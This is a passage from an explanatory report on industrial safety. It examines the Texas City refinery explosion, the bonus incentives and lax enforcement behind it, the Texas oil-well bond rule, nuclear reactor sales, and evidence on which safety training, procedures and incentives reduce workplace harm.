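Some changes would have protected people even if the operators had made every one of these mistakes. British investigators had recommended an automatic cut-off after a similar overfilling accident at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, but the Texas City tower had none. A cut-off would still have needed maintenance and a crew that didn't override it. The alarm linked to the level gauge was on throughout the startup, but operators had grown used to that, having run the tower for more than 50 hours with it on over the 19 startups.

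Amoco and BP had several chances to replace the blowdown drum with a safer system. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, cited a similar drum as unsafe in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced the blowdown drum with another of the same kind, although its own standard required a safer system when it made major changes. In 2002 engineers asked whether a new flare line nearby should be wide enough to serve this unit as well. The refinery manager saved $150,000 by choosing the narrower pipe, while the explosion cost more than $1.5 billion.

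Moving the trailers would have been the cheapest protection and would probably have saved all 15 lives even if the tower had still overflowed. The site's rules required an analysis for any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit. Nobody on the team that reviewed the first trailer knew how to do the analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Nine more trailers arrived with no review. BP had put the trailers there because the spot was convenient for maintenance work across the road.

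### Bonuses, injury rates and leaks

The refinery's bonus plan gave cost a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the safety part depended only on the recordable injury rate. BP counted a death as one injury in this rate, so a death raised it no more than a cut that needed stitches. The performance contracts that helped set managers' bonuses covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but had no measure of process safety.

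Before the explosion, Texas City's injury rate was about a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 its managers told a senior executive that the rate was the best ever. But three workers died at the site that year, and a ruptured pipe caused a $30 million fire. Leaks and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase too large to be due to chance, though better reporting could account for some of it. BP's refining executives considered stepping in but decided against it because injury rates had improved, and one of them then raised the site's bonus scores.

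This is the neglect of unmeasured work that Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about, but BP had less excuse than the firms in their theory because it was already counting leaks and could have included them in the bonus formula.

A change to the bonus formula is a rough test of whether such a measure would have mattered. Until 2003, bonuses depended partly on how many process-safety repairs and other corrective actions the refinery completed on time. After managers dropped that measure, the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change. But budgets were also tight in those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. The 95% figure may also be too high, because staff sometimes marked work as finished when it wasn't. In 2003, for example, they recorded that a programme of emergency discussions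 for this unit was in place, but auditors found no sign of it that year or the next.

Budget targets reinforced the bonuses. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and Texas City nearly did so. An internal review in 2002 found that capital spending had fallen 84% between 1992 and 2000, and attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance. Even so, executives in London asked for another 25% cut for 2005. A planning document dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

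### Was it the people or the money?

BP's final report, as described in EHS Today's *BP* (2005), treated its staff's failure to follow procedures as a critical cause. If the operators had set the outlet valve as the instructions required, the tower would almost certainly not have overflowed. But managers certified those instructions as up to date every year, even though crews departed from them in nearly every startup. The instructions also did not cover a startup that one shift began and another finished.

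The competence argument is stronger for engineers and managers. BP normally required a safety review before restarting a unit after maintenance, partly to confirm that non-essential people had left the area. The coordinator responsible didn't know that the review applied to this unit, so nobody carried it out. Like the trailer team, he lacked knowledge that a short course could have supplied. More training might therefore have saved lives, but the people who most needed it worked outside the control room.

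Others blame leadership. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, led by James Baker, concluded that BP had not provided effective leadership on process safety, according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007). Texas City had nine plant managers in about eight years, so it was hard for any of them to see improvements through. Individual leaders may also have made a difference. The head of another BP refinery considered the 1999 cut unsafe and refused to make it in full, although he faced the same pressure from London. The last head of Texas City before the explosion had less success. He commissioned a frank survey of the site's safety problems and asked for more money, but his superiors reversed less than half of the proposed 2005 cut.

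The spending record and a bonus plan that rewarded savings far more than safety support the view that pay and investment were to blame. However, a 2004 industry comparison showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries. Its maintenance budget had grown by a third in 2003 and 2004, although much of the increase paid for breakdowns. Some of the missing safeguards, such as a clean sight glass or a different place for the trailers, would also have cost very little. But managers' bonuses gave them no reason to look for cheap ways to prevent an explosion, and the tight schedule discouraged it. Supervisors knew before the startup that the level gauge was faulty, but postponed the repair because they thought there was no time.

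Pay and investment explain more of the disaster than operators' competence does, because they help explain why the training was poor, the gauge was broken and the drum had no flare. Better bonuses alone might still not have prevented it. The Baker panel found serious process-safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, including four that had not had a comparable explosion. Its findings are therefore less vulnerable to hindsight than those of an investigation into a single accident. They also show that a refinery can have these problems for years without exploding, so nobody can calculate how much each problem raised the risk. BP paid for the panel, but Merritt judged it independent in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*.

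### What the industry changed

The clearest changes were to where people worked and to equipment. BP banned occupied trailers from areas where an explosion could reach them and moved many employees to a building away from the refinery. It found that 17 of the 22 blowdown systems at its American refineries handled flammable material, and promised to replace them. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, issued new guidance on trailers in 2007.

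Better equipment did not prevent another overfill. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a tower during a startup. A newly installed level gauge had failed, and the outlet was closed.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also asked the industry to agree on process-safety indicators. *Lagging* indicators count past failures, such as leaks. *Leading* indicators show whether protections are working, such as how many safety-critical instruments staff have tested on time. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts indicators into four tiers. Companies publicly report the top two, which cover more and less serious leaks. The lower two cover near misses and maintenance, and are mainly for each site's own use. Leaks are far more common than explosions, so they show trends sooner. However, companies can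 under-report them, and fewer small leaks need not mean a lower risk of a large one.

There is much less evidence on pay. No study has shown that changing executives' bonuses made refineries safer. BP changed its equipment, staffing and oversight in the same period, so a fall in leaks at its refineries could not be credited to any one change. None of the 16 recommendations in the Chemical Safety Board's final report mentions bonuses, although the report criticises BP's bonus plan at length. The Baker panel's ten recommendations included making managers more accountable for process safety and, as CBS News reported, having an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years.

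### Do process safety rules prevent disasters?

Since 1992, OSHA's Process Safety Management standard has required American companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals, including refineries, to analyse what could go wrong, maintain critical equipment, train operators and review changes to the plant. The standard was written to prevent accidents like the one at Texas City, but the refinery violated it in many ways. For example, it never finished a required study of whether the unit's relief system could handle an emergency.

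OSHA's main method of enforcement was meant to be a long, planned inspection by specialists. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors carried out only nine of these in the industries the agency had singled out as most dangerous, which had about 2,800 sites, and none was at a refinery. Britain spent between 80 and 150 days a year inspecting each of its nine refineries. OSHA chose most of its targets by their injury rates, so it overlooked Texas City for much the same reason that BP's executives did.

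OSHA's penalties were also too small to matter. Over the 20 years before the explosion, it collected $77,860 in fines from the refinery, about half of what the narrower flare pipe had saved. After the explosion it found more than 300 serious and deliberate violations and fined BP $21 million, its largest penalty until then. In 2007 it began a national programme of refinery inspections. In 2009 it proposed a further $87 million in penalties, mostly because BP, despite the earlier fine, had not fixed problems at Texas City that it had promised to fix. BP agreed to pay $50.6 million in 2010.

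Texas City shows that a rule can fail when inspectors seldom enforce it, but it doesn't show whether the rule prevents accidents elsewhere. The rule took effect across the country at once, so there is no comparison group. Disasters are also too rare for a before-and-after count to show whether the rule works. Suppose a country averaged two major refinery explosions per decade, and a new rule cut the average to one. Even without the rule, about four in ten decades would have one explosion or none by chance, so a single good decade would be weak evidence that the rule worked.

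Researchers could learn more by comparing leaks in places with different levels of enforcement. By 2007 California was inspecting every refinery annually, while federal regulators carried out almost no planned inspections. The Chemical Safety Board described this difference but did not compare accident rates, so its case for more inspections rests on expert judgement. The trials and inspection studies from mines and other workplaces offer some support, but they mostly measured everyday injuries.

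A more recent accident suggests that refineries have not fully learned the lessons of Texas City. In 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, caused a fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links that fire to the 2005 explosion.

OSHA's 1992 standard is still the main federal rule in late 2026. The Chemical Safety Board had asked OSHA to make companies review how mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts affect safety, but the standard still does not explicitly require this. OSHA has been considering a revision since 2013. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency strengthened its parallel rule, which is meant to protect people living near chemical plants, for example by requiring independent audits after some accidents. Most of the additions were not due to take effect until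 May 2027, and in 2025 the agency announced it would reconsider them. California has gone further than the federal government by requiring its refineries, since 2017, to assess how organisational changes, including staff cuts, could affect process safety.

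## Liability and ownership in oil drilling and nuclear power

BP survived the cost of the Texas City explosion, but a small company that did as much damage would have gone bankrupt and left most of the bill to other people. In 2002 Texas tried to prevent this by requiring all oil and gas producers to post a financial guarantee. Many of the smallest producers left the business, and blowouts and pollution fell. Around the same time, American utilities sold nearly half the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete to sell their power. The reactors' safety records did not get noticeably worse, although critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

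### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Suppose a firm is worth $1 million and has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. If a device costing $50,000 a year would remove the risk, the firm would lose $40,000 a year by buying it, while the public would be spared about $990,000 in expected damage. A firm worth $200 million would buy the device, because its own expected loss would be the full $1 million a year.

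Economists call the smaller firm *judgment-proof* because a court could not collect full damages from it. Raising the penalty, as MSHA did with its mining fines, makes no difference to a firm that already stands to lose everything.

Compulsory insurance can close the gap. An insurer covering the full $100 million would charge the firm about $1 million a year without the device and far less with it, so buying the device would save the firm money. But the insurer has to check that the firm has the device. If it charges every firm the same, an insured firm has even less reason to be careful than before, because its own $1 million is no longer at risk, a problem known as *moral hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' pricing, monitoring and refusals to cover careless firms outweigh moral hazard. Trout, who works for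 an AI insurance company, thinks this is most likely for catastrophes.

### The Texas bond rule

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug (seal) it. An unplugged well can leak methane and pollute groundwater. If its owner has gone out of business, it becomes an *orphan well*, and the state may have to plug it.

Texas had required some producers to post bonds since 1991, and in June 2001 the legislature extended the requirement to all producers. A company that issues a bond promises to pay the state if the producer doesn't clean up, and can then pursue the producer for the money. Under Section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code, producers can instead use a letter of credit, a cash deposit or insurance for plugging particular wells. A producer with up to ten wells needs a $25,000 bond, an amount that dates from 1991, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset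 Review Part III*. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that issuers base their prices on each producer's finances and safety record.

The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it renewed its annual licence during the following 12 months. The state assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose a later one. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used these dates to compare firms that already had bonds with firms that did not need them yet.

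### Which firms left

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the share of producers that left the industry each year. Its years run from March to February, and its sales figures are approximate and in 2010 dollars.

| Size of producer | Yearly sales | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | Under $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
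| Second fifth | $27,000–$86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | $86,000–$251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000–$1.05 million | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | Over $1.05 million | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

A $25,000 bond was about equal to the annual sales of the smallest producers. Most firms could pay a yearly fee for it, but a firm that nobody would cover had to put up the full amount. Louisiana, which had no such rule, had no similar wave of departures. Fewer Texas firms than usual left in 2003, so some of those that left in 2002 may have done so only a year or two earlier than they otherwise would have.

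Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leased sites passed to a new operator that year, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. Small firms' output fell by about 5% when they became bonded. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, though some high-cost production stopped.

### What happened to blowouts and water pollution

A blowout is an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69% after the legislature passed the law. Using Louisiana as a comparison group reduces the estimate to 51%, with a confidence interval from roughly 5% to 97%. The interval is wide because blowouts are rare, with fewer than two a month recorded in Texas between 1990 and early 2014.

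Violations of Texas's rules on protecting water and plugging inactive wells fell by 22% to 24% per lease, a change that was barely statistically significant. Violations by the largest producers barely changed, which makes it less likely that the fall was due to laxer inspections. Boomhower also checked the other rules that the state's oil regulator adopted in 2001 and 2002. Most were procedural, such as allowing firms to file permits electronically.

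The clearest change was in orphan wells. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month after it. Boomhower estimated the damage from an orphan well at about $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, but warned that the figure rests on strong assumptions. At that value, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would avoid nearly $19 million in damage a year.

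### Did the worst firms leave, or did the others improve?

The improvement probably came both from better practices and from the departure of the small drillers with the worst records. The American Economic Association's summary describes both. Gowrisankaran and colleagues, who compared Boomhower's early results with their own on coal mines, attributed the improvement to departures.

A rough calculation suggests that departures do not fully explain the fall in violations. Among the smallest 80% of producers, violations per lease fell by about a third. About 8 percentage points more of these firms left in 2002 than in 2001. If they held 8% of the group's leases, they would need to have had about seven times as many violations per lease as the firms that stayed for their departure to explain the whole fall. Some of them may have been that bad. But the very smallest firms were the most likely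 to leave and probably held less than a proportionate share of leases, so the gap would have to be even larger. On the other hand, the calculation omits leases that surviving small firms sold to larger companies.

For blowouts, nobody can separate the effect of greater care from the effect of firms leaving. Half of the state's blowout records lack the permit number that would identify the driller, so Boomhower could analyse only state-wide totals. He compared the periods before and after June 2001, nine months before any firm had to post a bond. Any improvement in those nine months came before the wave of departures, so greater care or some unrelated cause would have to explain it.

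The orphan-well figures come only from firms that were leaving, so they are better evidence of a change in behaviour. Bonded firms that left after February 2003 abandoned far fewer wells per lease than unbonded firms that left earlier. A bonded firm that abandons a well still faces a claim from whoever issued the bond. But the issuers had also turned away some of the riskiest firms by then, so screening may account for part of this improvement too.

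### Bonds that are too small, and bonds nobody will sell

The Texas bonds covered only a small part of the possible harm. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). For a firm with ten wells, a $25,000 bond would cover between 1% and 13% of the plugging cost. Oil & Gas Watch reports that Texas has been plugging urgent wells faster, but that the backlog keeps growing.

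Large companies can also avoid the cost of plugging old wells by selling them to firms that may never be able to afford it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operator in a typical year. Five years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar unsold wells, and the gap was widest when the buyer was small. Small firms may buy old wells because they can run them more cheaply, so not every such sale is an attempt to avoid plugging costs. Since 2024, California has required a guarantee for the full cost of plugging when low-producing wells change hands. Carbon Tracker, a think tank, found that these sales then fell substantially.

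Larger bonds would exclude more firms, including some careful ones. In 2003 some Texas legislators tried to undo parts of the bond rule. According to the House Research Organization, supporters argued that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, partly because the insurance market had changed after the attacks of September 2001. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) describes a small producer that could find nobody to underwrite a $25,000 bond and had to post the full amount in cash. When insurers withdraw from a whole market, a bond rule no longer separates safe firms from dangerous ones and instead favours firms with cash.

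### Selling reactors to profit-seeking owners

For decades American nuclear plants belonged to utilities, and state regulators set those utilities' prices to cover their costs. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety, while others expected them to manage the plants better.

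Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that stayed with regulated utilities, before and after the sales. She used four measures:

- initiating events, which are unplanned shutdowns or power changes that point to a malfunction;
- fires;
- serious enforcement actions by the regulator;
- the radiation that workers received.

All four improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates were imprecise because the events are rare. The sold reactors also generated more electricity, an increase of 10 percentage points according to Hausman's (2014) summary for the London School of Economics. One might have expected this to bring more accidents.

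The evidence of an improvement has since weakened. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they regarded as problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply, *Comment* (2019). The dispute is over whether safety improved, and neither side found that it got worse.

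### Why a plant that earns only while running may be careful

A nuclear plant costs a great deal to build but little to run. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour and spends $15 to produce it. It earns $600,000 a day above its running costs, so a fault that closes it for a month costs the owner $18 million before any repairs. An independent owner has to bear that loss, but a regulated utility could often pass much of it to its customers. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, a study of nuclear insurance, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) assumed that customers would pay 80% of the cost of replacement power after an accident.

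Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding output therefore applies less here, because looking after the equipment also keeps the plant running. But the incentive is to prevent faults, not to stop for a suspected one. A manager who would lose $600,000 a day may be slow to shut a reactor down as a precaution, which would itself reduce the count of unplanned shutdowns. Hausman's other measures partly guard against mistaking that reluctance for better safety. She also stressed that her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that the result may not hold for a plant close to permanent closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

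Few utilities had owned more than one or two reactors. The sales changed the owners' incentives but also brought more reactors under the same companies, so more experienced managers could explain part of any improvement.

### What the record cannot show about a meltdown

Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so Hausman assumed that it moves with the smaller events she counted. The absence of a meltdown since the sales is weak evidence about their effect on that risk. In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core meltdown at about 0.03% per reactor per year. At that rate, 50 reactors would have an 86% chance of running for ten years without one. If the sales had doubled the risk, the chance would still be 74%.

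Owners also have less reason to prevent the worst accidents than to prevent shutdowns. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may have cost the public less than it cost the utility that owned the plant, so the owner's own losses were a strong reason for care. A disaster like Chernobyl does far more harm outside the plant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that in the US, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the owner's liability at the most insurance the industry can get. This cap makes even a large nuclear company partly judgment-proof.

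If an accident costs more than the plant's private insurance covers, the law requires all reactor owners to share the excess. In 1987 private insurance covered $160 million, and each owner would then have paid up to $5 million per reactor. Congress has since raised the amounts. The owner of the damaged reactor would have paid the same as everyone else, so this requirement gave careless owners no more reason to improve than careful ones. Private premiums varied with a plant's safety record, but the gap between the best and worst was about $400,000 a year, less than one day's earnings in the example above.

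Dubin and Rothwell modelled how soon an owner would install a new safety system under different versions of the shared payment. Raising a uniform payment from $5 million to $65 million per reactor shortened the wait only from 3.8 years to 3.6. A $65 million payment with a 30% discount for owners who had installed the system cut the wait to 1.65 years. The model assumes that owners maximise profit, and nobody has tested its results on real plants.

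The industry also has its own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. An insurer owned by the plant operators uses the institute's findings to set premiums. An accident anywhere costs every owner money, so careful companies have a reason to pressure careless ones. But every American operator belongs to the institute, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect. Hausman's results can't be used to isolate it either, because the reactors that utilities kept faced the same inspections as those they sold.

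## Comparing the cases

The reactor sales changed owners, incentives and management at the same time, and most of the other cases also combined several changes. The table lists measures that mainly trained people first, then programmes that added procedures or oversight, and finally measures that changed what firms, workers or officials stood to gain or lose. The last column shows whether the people being judged could have improved the figures without reducing the harm.

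| What changed | Who had to respond | How researchers studied it | Effect on harm | Could those judged alter the figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator course for inserting central lines, Chicago | Junior doctors | One unit before and after | Infections 84% lower | Partly, since diagnosis takes judgement |
| Compulsory training, US quarries and gravel pits | Miners | Interrupted time series | No clear effect beyond the trend | Yes, mines report their own injuries |
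| Team training on top of checklists, France | Surgical teams | Randomised trial | No significant difference | Partly, for complications |
| Management training and meetings, two US mines | Supervisors and managers | Each mine against its neighbours | Lost-time injuries 46–48% lower | Yes |
| Team training with compulsory briefings, US veterans' hospitals | Surgical teams | Trained against untrained hospitals | 0.5 to 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations | No |
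| Infection programme, Michigan | Intensive-care staff | 103 units before and after | Infections 66% lower | Partly |
| Similar programme, England | Intensive-care staff | Staggered start | Infections 60% lower, but waiting units improved as fast | Yes, units chose who counted |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | Surgical teams | 101 hospitals before and after | No significant change in deaths | No |
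| More inspections, US mines | Mine owners | Mines with many extra inspections against mines with few | Fewer accidents, by an uncertain amount | Yes |
| Higher fines, US mines | Mine owners | Trend before and after | No detectable effect | Yes |
| Safety records in financial reports | Listed mining companies | Listed companies' mines against others | Injuries 13% lower | Yes for injuries, no for citations |
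| Medicare's refusal to pay for infections | Hospitals | Interrupted time series | No change beyond the trend | Partly |
| Bonuses, north-west England | Hospitals | Difference-in-differences | Deaths 0.9 percentage points lower at first, 0.1 after 42 months | No |
| Penalty for the worst quarter of US hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals on either side of the cut-off | No significant change | Yes, by testing less |
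| Trading stamps, two US mines | Miners | Before and after | Lost-time injuries 68–85% lower after two years | Only a little, because outsiders checked |
| Death ceilings, China | Officials | No comparison group | Reported deaths 45% lower | Yes, and some probably did |
| Bond rule, Texas | Oil and gas producers | Texas against Louisiana | Blowouts 51% lower, with a wide margin of error | Probably little |
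| Sale of US reactors | Plant owners | Sold against unsold reactors | No sign of harm, possibly some improvement | Partly, by delaying shutdowns |

The Texas City refinery has no row, because one explosion gives no rate to compare.

The size of the reported effect depends more on how researchers studied a measure than on what kind of measure it was. Seven rows report reductions of 45% or more. Four of them (Chicago, Michigan, the stamps and China) had no proper comparison group. In England the comparison removed most of the apparent effect, the Texas estimate was very imprecise, and the two management programmes covered one mine each. Where researchers compared many hospitals and counted deaths, the gains were much smaller or faded. Large effects in weak studies are probably exaggerated, so we can't rank training, procedures and incentives from these cases alone.

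### What reduced injuries across many industries

The broadest check is a review by Dyreborg and colleagues of studies of accidents to workers, done for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They searched for studies up to July 2015 and included 100, which evaluated 120 safety measures in settings from farms to hospitals. When studies were similar enough, they combined the results into an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference and a figure below 1 means fewer injuries.

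| Measure | Odds ratio for injury (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Engineering controls, within a year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Engineering controls that work whatever the worker decides | 0.31 (0.24–0.42) |
| Practical driver training, one company | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| Measures for individuals and the organisation combined, within a year | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |
| Group bonus for drivers, one company | 0.72 (0.53–0.96) |
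| Teaching alone, within a year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Inspections and enforcement, after one to three years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |

Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that measures aimed at a group or a whole organisation reduced injuries more than measures aimed at individuals. Engineering controls had the largest effects, and enforcement had a small but fairly consistent effect. A small effect can still matter if it reaches every workplace. In a country with 100,000 work injuries a year, a 5% reduction everywhere would prevent 5,000. A device that cuts injuries by 72% would prevent about as many if it were used only in workplaces that account for 7% of injuries.

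Needle injuries fell more in hospitals that removed the old needles than in one that left staff to choose the safer ones. In two hospital studies of needles designed to prevent accidental jabs, managers trained the staff and then took the old needles away, and injuries fell by 51% and 80%. A Texas hospital introduced safer devices but left the old ones available, and injuries fell by 22%. These were separate hospitals with different devices, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is what the hierarchy of controls would predict.

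Logging in West Virginia shows a similar contrast. Some companies replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines, and their odds of injury were 73% lower than in the rest of the industry. A separate safety initiative gave company representatives eight hours of training, along with site visits and incentives, and had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.44 to 2.27).

Laws followed the same pattern. An American law that made hospitals use safer needles cut needle injuries by about a third. Compulsory training at quarries and gravel pits, which Dyreborg and colleagues also reviewed, had no clear effect on most injuries. Both were legal requirements, so the difference may lie in what they required employers to do.

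The table may overstate the gains to expect in practice. The reviewers had one randomised trial each for engineering controls, enforcement and combined programmes. The trials' estimates (0.72, 0.99 and 0.88 respectively) were closer to no effect than those from the other controlled studies, and none was statistically significant. Some engineering results may also partly reflect regression to the mean. A paper mill more than halved its odds of injury after redesigning a production line, but that line had been having accidents about six times as often as the comparison department. Dyreborg and colleagues rated 42% of the 120 evaluations as low quality.

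### Training that changes behaviour

Reviews of training have found clearer effects on workers' behaviour than on injuries. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) covered 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. It found strong evidence that training improved workers' safety behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it reduced injuries, illnesses or symptoms. Robson and colleagues advised employers to keep training people but not to expect large effects on health.

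"Insufficient evidence" leaves open whether training prevents injuries. Safer behaviour may prevent few injuries if unsafe behaviour was not causing many, or the trials may have been too small or too short to detect the benefit.

Many studies of safety programmes did not measure whether accidents or injuries fell. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which RAND Europe produced for the safety charity, examined 53 reviews published since 2015. One of them covered 90 evaluations of safety training, only three of which measured accident or injury rates. Another covered 16 programmes in the dairy industry, and none measured injuries or deaths. Most studies instead measured outcomes such as workers' knowledge or their opinion of the safety climate, and few tested whether improving these would reduce accidents.

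RAND's researchers concluded that some measures work in particular settings but that nobody can yet draw general conclusions across industries. They counted the review by Dyreborg and colleagues among the 18 done to a high standard. That rating reflects how carefully the reviewers worked, and a careful review can't make up for weak studies. The ranking of engineering above teaching is still the best available summary for everyday injuries, but the exact ratios are much less reliable.

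### Where the cases fit this pattern

The veterans' hospitals fit the reviewers' results fairly well. Their programme combined a course for individuals with a procedure for the whole organisation, the kind of mixture that did better than teaching alone. Later evidence also fits, since a non-randomised study found a clear benefit and the French randomised trial could not confirm one. But the French trial tested only the course, and a combined programme can still fail, as Michigan's did in surgery.

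The two mines that trained managers fit too, although the evidence is limited. In one industrial plant, a researcher tried to change how supervisors dealt with safety, and compared about 190 of their workers with a similar number elsewhere in the plant. The odds of a minor injury were 75% lower among the workers whose supervisors took part (interval 42% to 89%). Dyreborg and colleagues found four studies of this kind, but only that one met a reasonable standard and counted injuries. In another of the four, construction foremen received feedback every two weeks on how they talked to their crews about safety, but the crews' view of the safety climate barely changed.

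The reviewers counted programmes like these as group measures rather than individual ones. Their finding that group measures work better is therefore not simply a finding against training, because teaching the person who directs the work can count as a group measure.

Dyreborg and colleagues noticed larger effects where inspectors issued citations or penalties than where they only visited or advised, yet mining accidents did not detectably fall after fines rose in 2007. The studies behind the first finding compared inspected workplaces with others, however, so every penalty came with an inspection. The closest test of tougher penalties alone comes from Spain, where penalty points for drivers and stricter traffic offences had mixed results for injuries from road accidents at work. Penalties plausibly need inspectors to be effective, though the evidence comes from few places.

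The reviewers' figures also give a reason to doubt the largest estimate for mine inspections, a 42% fall in accidents at surface mines, which is about eight times the typical effect of enforcement elsewhere.

Rewards tied to injury counts are harder to judge, because the reviewers found only two studies of economic incentives. In Finland, farmers had a financial reason to make fewer injury claims. Claims fell for injuries causing less than 30 days of disability but not for those causing longer disability. Under-reporting would produce this pattern. But the fall was not largest for injuries with no lost days, which were the easiest to hide, so part of it may reflect fewer injuries.

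A Danish bridge and tunnel project raises a similar doubt. The project ran a safety campaign and, twice a year, gave the workers at the safest site an award to share. Injuries fell by about 25%, but only 10% of workers said they had changed their working habits. A hospital introduced lifting equipment and charged each clinical unit for its own staff's injuries. Reported injuries fell although staff seldom used the equipment, and the reviewers thought the charge had discouraged reporting.

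The trading stamps did much better than any of these, and outsiders had checked the figures. Neither incentive study in the review resembles the Texas bond rule or the sale of reactors, so the cross-industry evidence can't confirm or contradict the results of those two cases.

### Why "which reduced harm more?" has no single answer

The simplest way to answer the question would be to try several measures on similar workers at the same time, but researchers have rarely done this. *Road safety improvement in large companies* (1996) reports an unusually good attempt at Televerket, the Swedish telephone company. Four groups, each of about 900 drivers, received different measures, and a fifth group received none. The researchers tracked accidents per distance driven for two years.

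- One group had nearly eight hours of practical training in manoeuvring, skidding and describing hazards aloud while driving.
- One met three times in small groups to discuss road safety problems and suggest solutions, which the company had agreed to follow up.
- One received campaign films, leaflets and talks.
- One had a shared bonus. A typical unit with 30 cars started the year with 6,000 kronor and lost 100 or 200 for each accident that a member caused. The unit spent the rest on something like a party or a trip.

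Accident risk fell in the discussion and training groups compared with the drivers who received nothing. Dyreborg and colleagues later calculated odds ratios of 0.53 for discussion, 0.60 for training, 0.72 for the bonus and 1.39 for the campaign, though the campaign's apparent harm could be due to chance. Colleagues sharing a bonus might have discouraged one another from reporting accidents, so the bonus result is less certain than the training result. The confidence intervals for discussion, training and the bonus overlap too much to rank the three.

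Other head-to-head comparisons were too small or found nothing:

- Young workers who learned to use box cutters safely had an odds ratio for injury of 0.91, against 0.51 for those given a safer cutter. Neither result was statistically significant.
- In a randomised trial on hospital wards, a one-hour interactive talk gave an odds ratio of 0.45 and safer needles gave 0.72. These favour the talk, but the margins of error are so wide that safer needles could easily be the better choice.
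- Officials in the Canadian province of Ontario randomly assigned firms to inspections, to advice from safety consultants, or to neither. The odds ratios were 0.99 and 1.05.

*Combining Systems and Teamwork Approaches to Enhance the Effectiveness of Safety Improvement* (2017) pooled the five British operating-theatre experiments and found that training and redesigned procedures together improved teams' performance most. But the researchers did not measure injuries to patients, and they tracked performance for only three months before and three months after the changes.

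The cases are also hard to compare because studies classify measures differently. Armstrong and colleagues treated new policies as measures aimed at people. One of these policies gave surgeons a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of work, and both surgeons' stress and patients' complications fell. By the definitions used for the cases above, a compulsory break is a structural measure because it changes the procedure around the work. Reclassifying that study would make training look slightly worse and structural measures slightly better.

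Even two well-measured results may be hard to compare because they measure different harms. If the Michigan programme prevented two-thirds of the 695 infections a year in its units, it avoided about 460 infections a year. The 74 trained veterans' hospitals had about 63,000 operations a year in the study's sample, so a reduction of 0.5 to 2 deaths per thousand would mean between 31 and 126 fewer deaths a year. To judge which programme reduced harm more, we would need to know how many of the 460 infections would have been fatal and decide how to weigh the suffering caused by the rest. A manager would also want to know the cost of each programme, which most of the studies did not measure.

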